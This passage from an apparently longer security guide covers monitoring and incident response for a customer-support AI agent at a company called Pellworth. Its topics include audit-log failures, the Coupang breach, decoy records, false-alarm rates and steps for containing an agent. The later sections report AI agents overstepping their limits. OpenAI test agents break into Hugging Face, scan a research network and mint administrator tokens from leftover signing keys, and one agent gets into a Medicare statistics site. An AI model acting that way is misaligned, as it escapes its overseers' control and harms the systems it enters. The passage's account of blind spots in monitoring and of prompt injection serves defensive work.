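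*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 43% of organizations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% ran them under a person's identity. Only 32% could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. The summary leaves out "very," which makes the other 68% sound worse off than they may be. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to the person or system that started it. An identity-management vendor sponsored the work.

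Even a well-designed log can miss entries without anyone noticing. In July 2025 a researcher at the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarize a file without leaving an entry for it in the audit log, depending on how the user worded the request, and that this could happen by accident. Microsoft fixed the flaw that August but told the researcher it had no plans to inform customers, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that one missed subscription setting can still make Copilot activity disappear from a company's monitoring.

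OpenAI lost part of its customers' audit logs between November 2025 and February 2026, after engineers split up a service and set one variable incorrectly. The missing entries covered the creation and deletion of API keys and service accounts. OpenAI rebuilt some of them from other data but could not recover the field showing who had acted (OpenAI, 2026). The company had no alert for a drop in the number of log entries and learned of the problem from a customer. Pellworth can detect a similar loss by having the agent open a dummy record every hour and checking that the log entry arrives.

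### The Coupang inquiry

The best-documented case of missing logs hindering an inquiry involved customer records and a former insider, though not an AI agent. A developer at Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, kept a signing key after leaving the company and used it to forge the passes that customers receive when they log in. Between April and November 2025, the developer took names and email addresses from nearly 34 million accounts. Coupang began investigating only after a customer reported a suspicious email.

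On November 19, the science ministry ordered Coupang to preserve its records. Digital Today reported the ministry's finding that Coupang left its automatic deletion running and lost about five months of web access logs. Daum's *Coupang faces record-high fine of $409 million over last year's data breach* reports that the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), found that Coupang deleted five months of access logs by hand on November 27, six days after the PIPC's own preservation order. The two accounts also differ on which logs were lost.

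Despite the gaps, investigators still had 664 billion log entries and could establish the rough scale of the theft. The regulator said the gaps made the inquiry more difficult and announced a criminal complaint (The Korea Times, 2026). It also fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won, about two thirds of it for the leak itself (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*). Coupang has signaled that it will challenge the penalty in court.

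Digital Today reports that Coupang's policy was to delete logs after six months. The theft began seven months before anyone noticed, so a company with that policy would have lost the first weeks of evidence even if it had obeyed every order. Planted text can also sit in a customer record for months, so Pellworth has good reason to keep its agent records for at least a year.

### Behavior analytics without a working day

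User-behavior analytics software learns each employee's habits and raises an alarm when they change. SecurityInfoWatch lists the classic signs as unfamiliar hours, new tools and unusual data movement. An agent works at all hours, and the amount it reads rises and falls with the number of tickets.

Some of what employees do is also harder to see when they work through an agent. An employee who asks an assistant to summarize pricing and renewal risks may never open a document, so the usual downloads and file transfers don't appear. Proofpoint's *Insider Risk in 2026* suggests looking at the prompt, which can reveal what the employee wants before any data moves. Proofpoint sells such monitoring, but the suggestion is sound wherever an employer can record prompts. However, a dishonest employee can still word a request innocently.

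To detect misuse by the agent itself, Pellworth should compare its actions on each ticket with its actions on others of the same type. Most invoice questions need one customer lookup and perhaps a help article, so a search for server setup guides would be suspicious. A request for a customer unrelated to the ticket is also a warning sign, even though the connector will now refuse it. New destinations are a less useful sign for ticket replies, since new customers write in every day, but a link to a domain that no earlier reply has used is worth checking. Pellworth has to relearn these patterns after each model change, or the new model's normal behavior may set off alarms on hundreds of tickets at once.

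Decoy records are invented entries that no real task needs. If Pellworth mixed 400 fake contacts into its 400,000, a thief who copied k contacts at random would pick up at least one decoy with probability

1 − (1 − 400/400,000)^k.

That is about 18% for 200 contacts and 95% for 3,000. Each decoy can have an email address that Pellworth controls, so a message to it would reveal a theft even if the logs had failed. Pellworth would have to keep the decoys out of its own mailings and sales reports.

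In the document store, a fake password is a better trap than a fake document. An ordinary search may return a planted file by chance, so the alarm should go off only when somebody tries to log in with the password.

### Counting the false alarms

Assume again that one ticket in 10,000 carries an attack and that 1% of attacks succeed. The agent then follows a planted instruction in 0.156 of its 156,000 tickets a year, or one in a million. If an alarm catches a share d of those tickets and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the chance that a given alarm is real is

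P(real | alarm) = (d × 0.000001) / (d × 0.000001 + f × 0.999999).

The table uses invented but reasonable values for d and f:

| Alarm | Catches | Wrongly flags | False alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual behavior for this type of ticket | 90% | 1% | 1,560 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Unusual behavior and a new link destination | 72% | 0.005% | 8 | 1 in 70 |
| Use of a decoy | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.16 | 1 in 3 |

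The first alarm would produce 30 false alarms a week despite its apparent accuracy, and an analyst could work for years without seeing a real one. The estimate for the second depends on the two signs being independent, and on the new destination alone catching 80% of cases and wrongly flagging 0.5%. In practice, a customer with an unusual problem might trigger both signs. Pellworth also couldn't confirm the decoy's false-alarm rate from one year of tickets, because 156,000 tickets are too few to measure a rate of one in a million.

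Weak alarms can still be useful if the response disrupts little work. Holding 30 replies a week until an employee has read them would delay 1% of tickets, whereas shutting down the agent 30 times a week would make it useless. The hold has to be automatic because Trellix's respondents needed about seven hours to detect an incident. But in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 11% of respondents said they automatically block an agent's actions when they exceed its scope.

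### Limits on watching employees

The agent's prompts contain whatever employees type, which may include questions about sick leave or how to complain about a manager. European data protection law requires employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring, keep it proportionate and tell staff about it. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of an engineer whose employer dismissed him after reading his private messages. The Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior. US law generally gives private employers more freedom to monitor, though some states, including New York, require written notice.

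Pellworth could automatically check tools, customer accounts and destinations for everyone, and let a person read the prompts only after an alarm, with a recorded reason and a colleague's approval. This would miss some misuse that only the prompts' wording reveals, but fewer people would read the log, which is full of customers' data and therefore worth stealing.

If alarms about chat users are false anywhere near as often as the first one in the table, an employee who sets one off is almost certainly innocent. Before questioning her, Pellworth should check what text the agent had read.

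### Responding before the cause is clear

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (Synergetic Solutions, 2026) is a practice exercise about an invented company much like Pellworth. The company's support agent changes data belonging to 19 customers, using a credential that should have expired months earlier. The staff have to respond without knowing whether somebody tricked the agent, stole its key or wrote faulty software, but the same steps, in the same order, suit all three causes.

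Pellworth can stop an agent in seconds without accusing anybody, whereas suspending an employee may require a manager, a lawyer and continued pay, and can harm someone who did nothing wrong. But Pellworth has to stop every copy of the agent and, as Goli advises, cancel any queued actions. It also has to replace the agent's work, which would take about seven people at 430 tickets a day and 60 customer records per worker.

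That cost can make staff hesitate. In June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's research network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and a week later the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, according to OpenAI's technical report. Pellworth should decide in advance who can stop its agent at night, and practice stopping it. The analyst firm IDC (2026) found that 35% of security leaders could not shut down a rogue agent once it was running.

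Pellworth has to cancel the service account's tokens, because they work even while the agent is off, and replace the key used to issue them. It should then try an old token to confirm that it fails, since some cancelled tokens remain valid until they expire. At OpenAI, agents in a later test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a cache and used it to make themselves new administrator tokens. If the agent acts with an employee's delegated access, Pellworth can revoke the agent's tokens and leave the employee's account open, unless she is a suspect.

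**Preserving the prompts and logs.** Someone should switch off automatic deletion and save the agent's records, instructions, model version and connector settings. This can start while a colleague revokes the tokens, but it shouldn't delay the revocation. In Baron's survey, 42% of organizations said they would contain an agent by terminating the computing environment it runs in, which may destroy anything not yet logged. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC (2026), referred the phone company LG Uplus to investigators for tampering with evidence, including decommissioning affected servers before an inquiry. Fortune (2026) reported that even OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of its agents' activity logs in the Hugging Face case.

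A model asked to explain its misbehavior writes a plausible account from whatever is in its prompt, so investigators can't treat its answer as testimony the way they could treat a suspended employee's. Pellworth can instead rerun the saved prompt against fake connectors, 20 times with the suspicious text and 20 times without it. If the agent misbehaves in 15 of the first set and none of the second, the text almost certainly caused the misbehavior.

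**Pellworth should find the planted text and everything that read it.** The agent's records list each ticket and document it read, so Pellworth can search those records for every task that included the text. It also has to look for rewordings and copies the agent may have written into notes or summaries. Other agents may have read the same record, including some the security team doesn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents. Pellworth should move the text somewhere no agent can read it and keep a copy as evidence.

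An investigation needs to establish what data left the company. Google Cloud recommended that Salesforce customers affected by the Drift theft check the Drift connection's logins, activity and queries, then search the exposed data for passwords and keys. Pellworth can compare what the CRM system returned with what the agent sent. If the system returned 12,000 contacts and the agent's replies contained 200, the company has to account for the other 11,800 before concluding that the loss was small.

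**Notifying those affected.** The law may require a company to report an incident before it knows what happened. South Korean law gives companies 24 hours to report an incident, and Coupang took more than two days. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, allows 72 hours to report most personal data breaches to the regulator. The European Commission proposed a longer period in 2025, so Pellworth should check the current rule.

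Early counts can also be badly wrong. Coupang first reported 4,536 affected accounts, and the final figure was about 7,400 times higher. Pellworth should therefore state in its first notice what it has not yet established. Waiting for a complete account can take far too long. After an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics site, 12 weeks passed before the Australian agency responsible heard about it, according to Goli. Pellworth should first notify customers whose passwords or keys were in the exposed tickets, because they can still replace them before a thief uses them.
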